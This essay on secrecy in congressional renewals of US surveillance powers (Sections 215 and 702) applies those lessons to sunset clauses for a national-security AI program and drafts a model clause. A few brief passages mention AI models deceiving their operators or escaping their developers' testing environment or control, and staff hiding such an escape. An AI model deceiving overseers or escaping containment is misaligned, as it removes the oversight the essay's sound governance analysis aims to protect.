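Every member can read what the government publishes, such as yearly statistics and redacted court opinions. Public statements are less reliable. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026) describes the question as an attempt to get Clapper to acknowledge the telephone records program, which Snowden exposed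 a few months later. Wyden sat on the Intelligence Committee and knew the answer, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting Clapper in public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, though their own chamber can discipline them.

Members can learn more in closed hearings. In October 2009 intelligence officials described the bulk telephone program at a closed House hearing on renewing the PATRIOT Act. The public could not read their statement, *NSA Joint Statement Before the House* (Leiter, 2009), until four years later. When the House Judiciary Committee held an entirely closed hearing on Section 702 in 2016, the ACLU (2016) objected that the public shared members' constitutional concerns. Members can question officials closely in such a hearing, but outside experts can't point out what the officials got wrong or left out.

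Sometimes a committee invites other members to read a classified paper in a secure room. Wyden used this method in April 2026, when he left a letter about a secret legal interpretation of Section 702 for House members and cleared staff to read. The most sensitive matters may go only to a few congressional leaders, as happened with the Bush administration's surveillance outside FISA.

Even people with security clearances can't review information that nobody has recorded. According to Wyden, FBI searches in sensitive categories, which include politicians and journalists, more than tripled in 2025, and the FBI would not explain why. The Justice Department's inspector general had urged the FBI to log every request for its deputy director's approval of such a search. The FBI refused, saying this would take additional resources.

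### The briefing papers of 2009 and 2011

The Section 215 renewals of 2010 and 2011 are the clearest case of Congress extending a power while its main use was secret. The statute let the government obtain records relevant to an investigation. Nobody could tell from those words that the FISA Court had, since 2006, read them to cover records of nearly every call handled by the telephone companies involved.

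In September 2009 Silvestre Reyes, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked for a document explaining the program. The Department of Justice (2009) sent a five-page paper on 14 December and agreed that all members should have access to the information when they considered renewal. In its letter, the department gave the coming vote as the reason for sharing the paper, which supports Lauenroth's argument that a sunset pushes the executive to disclose more.

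The paper disclosed that the NSA collected records of "substantially all" calls handled by the companies, including calls entirely within the United States. It also described a similar program for email, which used the pen register power and so was not subject to the sunset.

The briefing paper was much less frank about how the NSA had broken the rules. It mentioned "technical compliance problems" and human errors, and said that no one had found intentional violations. A FISA Court order from March 2009, which the government published in 2013, was far harsher. The main privacy rule allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that it reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. Instead, the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Members who read only the briefing paper would not have learned this.

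The paper called the two programs "vital," but its declassified text named no attack that they had prevented. Its main example predated both programs. The NSA had intercepted calls from Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, to a safe house in Yemen without realizing that he was calling from San Diego. The example shows why call records can be useful, but the agency already knew about the safe house. Requesting the records of calls to that one number might have been enough to locate him, without collecting everyone else's.

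Members had to read the paper in the committee's offices, during a limited period and with committee staff present. They could not copy it or take their notes away. The only staff who could see it were cleared staff of the intelligence and judiciary committees and the party leadership. Most members therefore had to assess a complicated legal program without their own advisers. No public count exists of how many members read it.

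On 2 February 2011 the Department of Justice (2011) sent both intelligence committees an updated version under similar conditions, and again recommended making it available to every member. The Senate committee did, but the House committee did not. After the papers became public in 2013, Representative Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, asked what had happened. International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* quotes his spokesman as saying the committee confirmed that it had withheld the document "in its own discretion".

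Members first elected in 2010 had also missed the earlier paper, as Amash complained in the Washington Examiner's *Justin Amash*. They were a large class, and the May 2011 renewal would have failed if 49 of the representatives who voted for it had voted no. It is unknown how many would have changed their votes. The committee's spokeswoman said in 2013 that its chairman had held classified briefings open to all members before the vote. Some members might have learned of the program there, but only if they attended and knew what to ask.

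Some longer-serving members were also unaware of the paper. IVN's *Justin Amash Claims Documents Were Withheld on NSA Programs* quotes Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat elected in 1998, as saying he had not known about it. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, maintained that Congress had known about the program. Her committee had known, and every senator had at least had the chance to read about it, but the same was not true of the whole House in 2011.

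### The appeals court's answer in 2015

The government later argued in court that Congress had approved the program by renewing Section 215. When Congress re-enacts a law without change, judges may presume that it knew and accepted how courts or agencies had interpreted the law. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided on 7 May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York refused to apply that presumption.

The judges first found the government's reading inconsistent with the text. Section 215 required records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation", but the government could not identify a particular investigation to which everyone's telephone records were relevant. It was in effect treating all counterterrorism work as one enormous investigation. Congress had also barred use of the power for threat assessments, which are preliminary inquiries that the FBI can open without specific facts. The NSA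 was collecting records before even that kind of inquiry had begun.

The court also worried that the government's argument had no limit. If records count as relevant because they might be useful one day, the government could collect everyone's financial and medical records too. The judges thought such a large change would require substantial debate and unmistakable language from Congress.

The court then noted that the executive had deliberately limited knowledge of the program, that the House committee had not shared the 2011 paper, and that the FISA Court had not published any of the opinions approving the program until 2013. The judges reasoned that a renewal could not amount to approval when the public and much of Congress did not know the program existed.

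The ruling left the renewals intact, and Section 215 remained law until it expired. The FISA Court, which the New York judges could not bind, continued to disagree with them about what the section allowed. But the decision gives the executive a legal reason to tell Congress how it interprets a power, because a later renewal may not protect a hidden interpretation in court.

### Testing the claim of 54 plots

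In June 2013, after the leaks, NSA director Keith Alexander defended the program by saying that the agency's surveillance had contributed to 54 counterterrorism successes around the world. The total included cases from both the telephone program and Section 702, and some involved support for terrorists rather than plots. Officials later said that 13 of the cases had a connection to the United States, and that telephone records had contributed to 12 of those. In July the agency's deputy director told senators that only one came close to being a case that would have failed without the records, that of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group.

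PCLOB, the federal privacy board, examined the classified evidence and reported in January 2014. *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2019) quotes its finding that the telephone program had made no concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The board knew of only one case in seven years in which the program had arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect. That suspect was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. President Obama's review group, which included a former acting head of the CIA, also concluded that the program had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary Section 215 orders.

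In 2020 a federal appeals court in California reviewed the classified record of the one remaining case, the taxi driver's prosecution. It concluded that the record did not support the impression officials had given of the program's role.

Independent review sometimes supports the agencies. In July 2014 the same board found Section 702 valuable and counted about thirty cases in which information from it had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. Someone who heard only the figure of 54 would not have known that the evidence for Section 702 was much better than the evidence for the other program.

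The board's February 2020 report covered the smaller telephone program that Congress created in 2015. That program had produced fifteen intelligence reports, two of which contained information new to the FBI. One led the bureau to check a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The public could read these findings before the March 2020 deadline, whereas the evidence on the earlier program came out only after Congress had renewed that program twice.

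The board had no members when Congress voted in 2010 and 2011, so it could not test the government's claims about bulk collection at the time. It was barely functioning during the 2026 debate. President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican, two members short of a quorum. Staff could still write reports, as they did on Section 702 in April 2026, but the board could not adopt findings or recommendations. No new members are known to have joined since.

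### Secret facts in later renewals

The first renewal of Section 702, in 2012, had a similar problem. Wyden recalls that the executive branch refused to acknowledge publicly that it was searching the collected data for Americans' messages without warrants. Many members did not know about the searches.

In 2024 Congress greatly broadened Section 702's definition of a communications provider in response to a secret ruling. A company had challenged a directive, arguing that it was not the kind of provider the law covered. The FISA Court agreed in 2022, and the appeal court upheld that decision in 2023. The published opinions omit the type of business, though press reports said the dispute involved data centers. A narrower definition might have revealed the redacted information, which helps explain the broad wording.

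The Biden administration promised to use the new definition only in limited circumstances, which were secret. According to Wyden, the law does not bind later administrations to that promise. He also reported that in public testimony in March 2026, the NSA declined to claim that the provision had produced any intelligence value. Members had therefore voted for a power that ordinary readers of the law could not accurately describe. The ACLU had objected for much the same reason when Congress considered changing the law in response to an earlier secret ruling by a FISA judge.

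### The opinion of March 2026

The FISA Court opinion of 17 March 2026, which let collection continue after the lapse, also found serious problems with how agencies searched the data. Most of what outsiders know about the opinion comes from news reports. The American Prospect, citing the New York Times, reported that the court had ordered agencies to redesign their filtering tools so that they comply with the rules on searches for Americans' information. *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io article based on reporting by Wired, explains that these filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records.

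The administration had sent members unclassified talking points about the ruling before the House votes in April. It could therefore describe the ruling while seeking votes without letting the public read the opinion and judge whether the description was fair.

On 30 April, hours before Section 702 was due to expire, Wyden asked the Senate to approve a three-week extension that required the government to declassify the opinion within two weeks. The transcript on congress.wiki (2026) shows that Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, objected and wanted at least 45 days. He argued that members needed time to negotiate in secure rooms with the officials who ran the program. He also accused Wyden of misrepresenting classified material in public and warned of possible consequences.

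The Senate needed unanimous consent to pass an extension that day, so Wyden could block it alone. He agreed to a 45-day extension in return for a promise from Cotton and Mark Warner to write to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) described this as a deal that would guarantee release. But in the letter, whose text appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026) from Wyden's office, the senators told the officials only that they "expect" publication within 15 days, a request the executive could ignore.

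The administration ignored the 15-day deadline, which passed in mid-May. On 3 June, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that he had left a classified account of the court's findings in the Senate's secure office. Only senators and their cleared staff, not voters, could read it before the Senate voted on 5 June.

Federal law also sets a 180-day deadline for declassifying significant FISA Court opinions, which for this opinion passed on 13 September. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it was still secret almost two weeks later. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, demanded an explanation by 6 November, along with the names of the officials responsible for the delay. EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November. As of 5 December, 83 days after the statutory deadline, the opinion is not known to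 have been published.

By contrast, ODNI released the March 2025 opinion, with redactions, on 12 September of that year, just inside the 180 days (ODNI 2025). The government can evidently prepare such a document in time, although the 2026 opinion may contain more sensitive material.

A legal requirement to publish within 15 days would have been stronger than the letter, but the administration might have missed that deadline too, as it did the one in September. Wyden would have had better protection if the extension had taken effect only after the opinion was public. With a few hours left before expiry, that condition would have caused a lapse, which some senators wanted to avoid even though collection could continue during one.

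Outsiders have also struggled to get other records before a vote. The Cato Institute learned through a lawsuit that the Justice Department had set aside documents about FBI violations in October 2023 but had not reviewed them by the April 2024 vote. Officials blamed a staff shortage. The Cato Institute (2026) complained of similar delays before the April 2026 votes. A lawsuit was more successful in 2015, when the Obama administration released a six-year-old report on the Bush-era surveillance program about five weeks before the PATRIOT Act deadline, according to PBS's *US releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report* (2015). The New York Times had sued for the report, so the deadline may not have prompted its release.

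### The case for secrecy

A foreign target who learns which services an agency can monitor may switch to another. This is a good reason to hide the names of companies and targets, and sometimes the existence of a technique. It can also be hard to disclose a legal interpretation without revealing the method. If the government had announced in 2006 that Section 215 allowed it to collect nearly all telephone records, terrorists would have learned that it had records of their calls.

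That argument is weaker when the method is already public. Foreign targets have known about Section 702 for years, and the government has published many redacted opinions about it. Wyden's bill would also have allowed redactions. An opinion about whether FBI staff recorded their searches for Americans should usually be easier to publish than one about a new way to intercept messages. The 2026 opinion may be an exception, but the administration has not publicly explained why it would be.

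Supporters of secrecy also rely on the intelligence committees, whose members follow the agencies for years, have expert staff and can visit the NSA. The Justice Department told other members in its papers that the committees had been fully briefed on the compliance problems. But this system requires most of Congress to trust a few colleagues, who may have grown close to the agencies they oversee. In 2011 the House committee also decided what the rest of the House could read, and it withheld the department's paper from other members. Common Dreams (2013) reported suspicion that it did so to protect the renewal, but the committee's motive is uncertain.

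The FISA Court provides another check, and the 2026 opinion shows that it does find fault with the government. But its judges have also accepted legal arguments, most notably for the telephone program, that other courts rejected after hearing from both sides. EFF (2023) makes a similar criticism about searches for Americans' messages, contrasting the FISA Court's approach with that of a federal appeals court in 2019. Court review can limit abuses and determine whether a program is lawful, but Congress has to decide whether the program is worth having.

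### How secrecy affects the vote

If members had simply lacked information, letting them read the briefing paper should have increased opposition to bulk collection. The votes don't show that.

| Vote | Access to information about the program | Share voting against the government |
|---|---|---|
| House, February 2010 | Paper available to all members in a secure room | 24% |
| House, May 2011 | Paper withheld from members outside the committee | 38% |
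| Senate, May 2011 | Paper available to all senators in a secure room | 24% |
| House, July 2013 | Program public after Snowden's leaks | 49% |

In 2011 opposition was higher in the House, where most members could not read the paper, than in the Senate, where every member could. House opposition was also higher that year than in 2010, when the paper was available. Opposition reached its largest share only after the public knew about the program. FAS's *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance*, published the day after the 2013 vote, doubted that any intelligence program could last long with 49 percent of the House against it.

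The comparison is rough because the 2010 election changed the House, another followed in 2012, and the 2013 vote was on ending the bulk program's funding rather than renewing three powers. Many members may also never have read the paper. Still, judging by the figures, public knowledge seems to have done much more to change votes than private access, which did little.

A plausible reason is that a member who discovers a problem in a secure room can't explain it to voters, ask outside lawyers about it or use it to persuade colleagues in open debate. In May 2011 Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the PATRIOT Act. He could not say what the interpretation was, and the Senate renewed the powers the same day.

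Secrecy weakens both the vote and the public's ability to judge it. In the House in 2011, it kept many members from knowing what they were renewing. Members who did have access faced much less of the outside pressure that might have made them act on what they read. The renewals of 2010 and 2011 are therefore poor evidence that Congress had considered bulk collection and approved of it. Secrecy doesn't guarantee renewal, however. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 while the court's opinion was still secret, and Wyden cited the secrecy as a reason to vote no.

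## Sunset clauses for a security-led AI program

A government program to build advanced AI for national security would probably be at least as secret as the surveillance programs, and a sunset clause would need to cover more. A surveillance law mainly gives officials a legal power, while an AI program also has staff, contracts, computers and trained models, all of which would still exist after the deadline.

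### Proposals and programs so far

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the top recommendation of the commission's 32 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities at every kind of mental work. It also wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and such contracts could easily run past a sunset date.

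A year later President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and told the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents. Genesis is only partly a security-led program. The platform must follow classification rules and can draw on national security sites, but most of the priority fields, such as manufacturing, biotechnology and fusion, are largely civilian. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

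The administration put more weight on security and rivalry during 2026. On 9 January the Secretary of Defense signed a six-page AI strategy with a classified annex, according to Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. In September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" along with an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to lead in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton leads the four-member force, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*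 (2026).

Genesis has no end date. Trump created it under existing law, so there is no Genesis statute to expire. The Secretary of Energy must report on it every year to the President, through the White House science adviser and the budget director, but the order does not require a copy to go to Congress. The first report was due on 24 November 2026.

### AI measures with an end date

Congress and its members have put end dates on several other AI measures, most of which are meant to study or regulate AI rather than build it.

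| Measure | Status | What ends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense act for 2026, Section 1535 | Law since December 2025 | Pentagon committee on advanced AI | 31 December 2027 |
| Defense act for 2026, Section 1533 | Law since December 2025 | Pentagon team that assesses AI models | By 2030 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Federal testing program | Seven years after enactment |
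| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | House draft, June 2026 | Ban on state laws about AI development | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Emergency orders against an AI model | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order |

The Pentagon committee has the best sequence of dates. Its job includes forecasting progress toward AGI and planning how the military should govern such systems. The law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Congress will then have eleven months to consider the findings before the committee expires. But the expiry won't affect any AI system the Pentagon has adopted by then. The assessment team in Section 1533 ends by 2030, two years after its deadline for assessing major systems (AGORA,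 *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the testing program in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part and to hand over, on request, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The tests would be classified. The Department of Energy would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. The program would end after seven years "unless renewed by Congress".

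That sunset is poorly drafted. It ends "the program", but a separate section forbids companies to deploy an advanced model unless they take part in the program, and that section has no end date. Read literally, the ban would continue after the only way to comply with it had disappeared. A court would probably avoid that result, but Congress shouldn't leave the problem to a court. The bill also has no rule for what the department should do, when the program ends, with the weights and code it has collected.

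A sunset on oversight also gives leverage to the companies being overseen, so it protects the public less than a sunset on a surveillance power does. Critics of the government can demand limits on a surveillance power that is about to expire, but when a testing program is about to expire, the companies it tests can demand weaker rules, because they only need to block the renewal in one chamber.

The June House draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, the same lead sponsors introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would block a narrower group of state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but with no end date.

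The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Unlike a typical sunset clause, these limits leave renewal to an official instead of the legislature. But they suit a fast-changing technology better than a seven-year term, and they prevent the Secretary from renewing an order just by changing its date.

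International projects can also start on temporary terms. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Its members aimed to replace them by January 1970 but took until 1973, and the interim terms stayed in force until then. If the founders of an international AI project wanted their deadline to matter, they would need a fallback that the project's most powerful members liked less than the temporary terms and that took effect if the deadline passed.

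### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

France has applied a sunset clause to an AI security tool. In 2023 Parliament allowed a trial of software that scans camera footage at sports and cultural events for signs of danger, such as an abandoned bag. The law barred the software from using facial recognition or biometric data. The government had to consult the CNIL, the national data protection regulator, before authorizing the software by decree (Vie publique, *Loi du 19 mai 2023 jeux olympiques et paralympiques*, 2023).

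The occasion for the law was the 2024 Paris Olympics. The human rights group LDH pointed out in *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024) that the government rushed it through Parliament in 2023, although Paris had won the Games in 2017. According to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, the end date moved during drafting from 31 December 2024 to 30 June 2025 and finally to 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. The CNIL apparently gave its opinion only on the version with the first date.

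The French Sénat reviewed the trial after the Games but could not decide whether to make the system permanent or abandon it. The way the authorities had run the trial produced results too limited and patchy to justify either. The senators saw several reasons to extend the trial.

The government had already tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. Its *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)* (Assemblée nationale), which the lower house adopted, would have moved the end date to 31 December 2027. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck the extension from the final bill because it had too little to do with the bill's original subject. The trial's end date had passed by then.

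The government tried again to extend the trial with a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, though the new end date fell more than two years before those Games. In December 2025 a committee rejected *Amendement n° CL7* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), a Socialist attempt to remove the extension, and *Amendement n° CL45* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), which would have ended the trial a year earlier. One supporter told an Assemblée nationale committee that the first trial had been too short, but that an experiment should not go on forever.

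By spring 2026 the government wanted to extend the trial again. On 20 May the Sénat (2026) took up an article in a public-order bill that would extend and widen it. According to an Assemblée nationale amendment, the article then dropped out of the bill in the lower house, where members proposed restoring it with a new end date of 31 December 2030. They wanted to replace an end date in 2027, so the previous extension had evidently become law.

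Parliament originally approved a trial of about 22 months. The 2027 date extends it to about four years and seven months, including the lapse, and the 2030 date would extend it to more than seven and a half years. Nobody had decided in advance what result would end the trial. Supporters used the weak evidence as a reason to continue, though it could have been a reason to stop. The same could happen with an AI program, since its managers could often say that the next model will provide better evidence.

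A constitutional rule against unrelated amendments caused the lapse, which had little to do with how well the software worked. The US Congress has no equally strong rule, so it could renew surveillance powers in defense and funding bills.

### What a sunset would have to reach

When a surveillance power expires, the government eventually loses its ability to compel phone and internet companies to help. A trained model on a government computer doesn't need that kind of help. Staff can copy it, move it to another agency or keep using it until somebody tells them to stop. A clause that ended only the program's legal authority would leave a dispute over whether the Energy Department could run the same models under its general power to do research.

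Annual funding may look like a stricter sunset than any in the surveillance record. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft instead capped funding for Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million. The department's temporary funding runs out at midnight on 11 December 2026.

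But around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, over four times the amount that Congress refused. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to it, according to Zhang. Even if he is right, Congress can't end a program with this many sources of support by rejecting one budget line. Funding lapses are also usually short, and the program can resume afterward.

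Unlike a wiretap power, a program also creates supporters. In July the Energy Department chose nearly 300 Genesis projects from applications from all 50 states (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). By October the total was 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). About 70 organizations have joined a Genesis consortium. Members of Congress who voted to end a program like this could expect complaints from laboratories and universities at home.

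The Manhattan Project is a warning because it was an emergency program that left permanent institutions behind. In the Genesis order, Trump credited it as a basis for the Energy Department and its national laboratories, which still operate about eighty years after the war ended. The analogy is useful on this narrow point, although *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

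### Rivalry, speed and secret evidence

Officials could also cite a race for super intelligence whenever an AI program came up for renewal. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in such a race and intends to win it. Officials could argue that a lapse would waste the lead if the country is ahead, or that the program must not stop if it is behind. Warnings about letting surveillance powers lapse are easier to check against events, although a lapse without incident is weak evidence against those warnings too.

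Singh points out that the Pentagon's strategy treats an AI arms race as a settled fact, and argues that nobody outside the AI labs can measure who is winning. That goes a little too far, because outsiders can test the models that companies release, though not the secret models that would matter most to a classified program.

The rivalry argument may still be correct. Agencies can resume surveillance after a lapse, though they will have missed some messages. An AI program that stopped for six months might lose its best researchers and a lead it could not regain. But if the program's models are dangerous, another six months of work could also do permanent harm. Legislators would be choosing between two risks with much less experience of either than they had with wiretaps.

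AI can also change faster than Congress usually reviews a law. Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the policy debate had shifted remarkably by July, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks. Suppose a measure of model ability doubles every six months. It would rise sixteenfold over a two-year term and more than 16,000-fold over a seven-year term. After seven years, Congress would be renewing a program that had little in common with the one it approved.

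Secrecy could hide the best reasons for ending the program as well as the evidence of its value. In the Section 215 case, members of Congress who knew about bulk collection could not explain it to the public. A member who learned in a secure room that a model had deceived its operators would have the same problem. Officials would often have a better reason for secrecy this time, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon might help someone else design one. They could still reveal that serious incidents had happened, and how often, without explaining the method.

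### Whether public concern would make renewal harder

Public concern about AI might make this program easier to end than a surveillance power. An accident with an advanced model could be very visible, unlike most losses of privacy under a wiretap law. Members who had voted for renewal could face blame for the accident, just as opponents of renewing a surveillance power fear blame for an attack.

Some members of both parties already express alarm. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calling the situation "a four-alarm fire". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

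But their bill is aimed at private companies. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so it might not cover a dangerous federal program. People who fear what companies might build may also prefer that the government build it, and people who fear China may want the government to move faster. The rejected Genesis budget is also weak evidence of public concern, because Congress turns down spending requests for many other reasons. Public concern would probably work against renewal most strongly if the program itself had an accident and the public learned of it.

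### A draft clause

The following clause applies lessons from the surveillance record to a program that Congress might authorize in 2027. A "covered model" is one that the government trained, or paid a company to train, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in both the Senate and House bills.

> (a) After 30 June 2029, no agency may spend money or use federal computers to train, improve or run a covered model, under any law or executive order. (b) Agencies may still store covered models securely, test their safety, protect them from theft, and buy commercial AI services. (c) Agencies may take up to 90 days after 30 June 2029 to close down existing work, but may not start a new training run. (d) By 1 March 2029 the President must publish the program's main capabilities, serious incidents, rule violations, legal interpretations and costs. If this account is late, agencies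 may not start any training run until it is published. (e) By 1 May 2029 the Comptroller General must publish an independent review that applies tests Congress set when the program began. (f) If the Comptroller General finds that a covered model has escaped its operators' control, subsection (a) takes effect 120 days after that finding, or on 30 June 2029 if that is sooner. (g) A bill to renew the program may contain nothing else. Each chamber must allow amendments and hold a recorded vote.

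Subsection (a) ends an activity instead of a single legal authority, because a program may rest on an authority that has no sunset. The NSA's bulk email program relied on the permanent pen register power, so the sunset on Section 215 did not apply to it. The Bush administration also collected messages outside FISA. A ban on spending would cover an AI program that rested on an executive order, and it would use one of Congress's strongest constitutional powers. However, the wording could also stop harmless research, and a model trained with less computing could be just as dangerous once training methods improve. A company could also develop a model at its own expense and sell the government access to it, which subsection (b) allows.

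The date is in June because December deadlines have gone badly. Six of the twenty surveillance deadlines fell in December, and each time Congress extended the law without changing anything else, four times inside a defense or funding bill. It made other changes to the law at five of the remaining fourteen, counting the 2008 replacement. Six cases don't prove that the month matters, but legislators in late December have little time and other bills they must pass. A deadline in June of an odd-numbered year also gives a newly elected Congress almost six months to prepare. Supporters of Section 702 could not have used the same reason to hurry a vote after the 2026 election.

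A two-year term would be a problem for a program that needs long-term investment. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor". If each renewal also lasted two years, a ten-year program would need four renewals. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of passing, the program would have a 66 percent chance of lasting the decade. At 80 percent, roughly the rate for longer-term surveillance decisions, that chance would fall to 41 percent. Knowing this, researchers and companies might not want to join. Congress could choose a four-year term instead, but would then rely much more heavily on the early expiry in subsection (f).

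The fallback in subsection (b) is deliberately mild. If a law spells out what the government can still do, a warning that the program will "go dark" is easier to answer. In the agenda-setter model, a tolerable fallback also lets the deciding legislator hold out for stronger limits. Requiring agencies to delete their models would have the opposite effect, because members would fear an irreversible loss. The weak point is the phrase "test their safety", which officials could stretch to cover development, much as they stretched "relevant" in Section 215. The independent reviewer would therefore still need access to the computers after expiry.

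Ninety days is much less than either savings clause in the record has allowed. When Section 702 lapsed, its clause allowed another 278 days, which removed most of the immediate pressure, and the PATRIOT Act clause still supports new orders more than six years after expiry. A short closing period maintains the pressure, but companies may charge more for contracts that could end abruptly, and some staff would leave before the vote. Agencies can usually save a partly trained model and resume work after a late renewal, so less of the computing would be wasted. Contracts should specify who holds the model weights after expiry, or a contractor could keep using them.

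Subsection (d) has a penalty because deadlines without one failed in 2026, when the administration missed two dates for releasing the FISA Court's opinion and collection went on. The penalty, a halt to new training runs, would give officials an immediate reason to publish. It could also delay valuable work over a genuine dispute about secrets. Rival states would learn something from even a careful summary, and officials might publish an account too vague to be useful. The Comptroller General could point that out in the review, but the review would come only two months before the deadline.

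The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, and serves a fixed fifteen-year term. The President can't remove the Comptroller General, whereas Trump removed enough members of the federal privacy board to leave it without a quorum. The office would need to hire people who understand advanced AI, many of whom have worked for the companies involved, and agencies might resist giving it their most sensitive files. France's experience supports setting the tests at the start, because inconclusive results there became an argument for more time. But Congress might choose poor tests, because nobody can predict well what the models will do two years later.

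Under subsection (f), an escape would force an early vote even if the program still had a year left. Nothing in the surveillance statutes worked this way. The FISA Court's 2009 finding that the NSA had broken the rules on telephone records did not bring the expiry date forward. But the threat of an early vote would give staff a strong reason to hide an escape or describe it as something less serious. Protecting whistleblowers and giving the reviewer direct access to incident records would help. The reviewer might also hesitate to make a finding that could close the whole program.

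Subsection (g) would prevent a repeat of 2009, 2017, 2019 and 2023, when members who opposed a surveillance renewal also had to vote against military or government funding. It allows amendments so that supporters can offer safeguards in return for votes, which the fixed wording of Canada's renewal resolution made difficult in 2007. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could still override this rule and put the renewal in a defense bill, but it would have to do so openly. A separate bill would also be easier to filibuster. Congress could avoid that by limiting debate and letting a simple majority decide in the Senate, but opponents would then lose much of the leverage the sunset was meant to give them.
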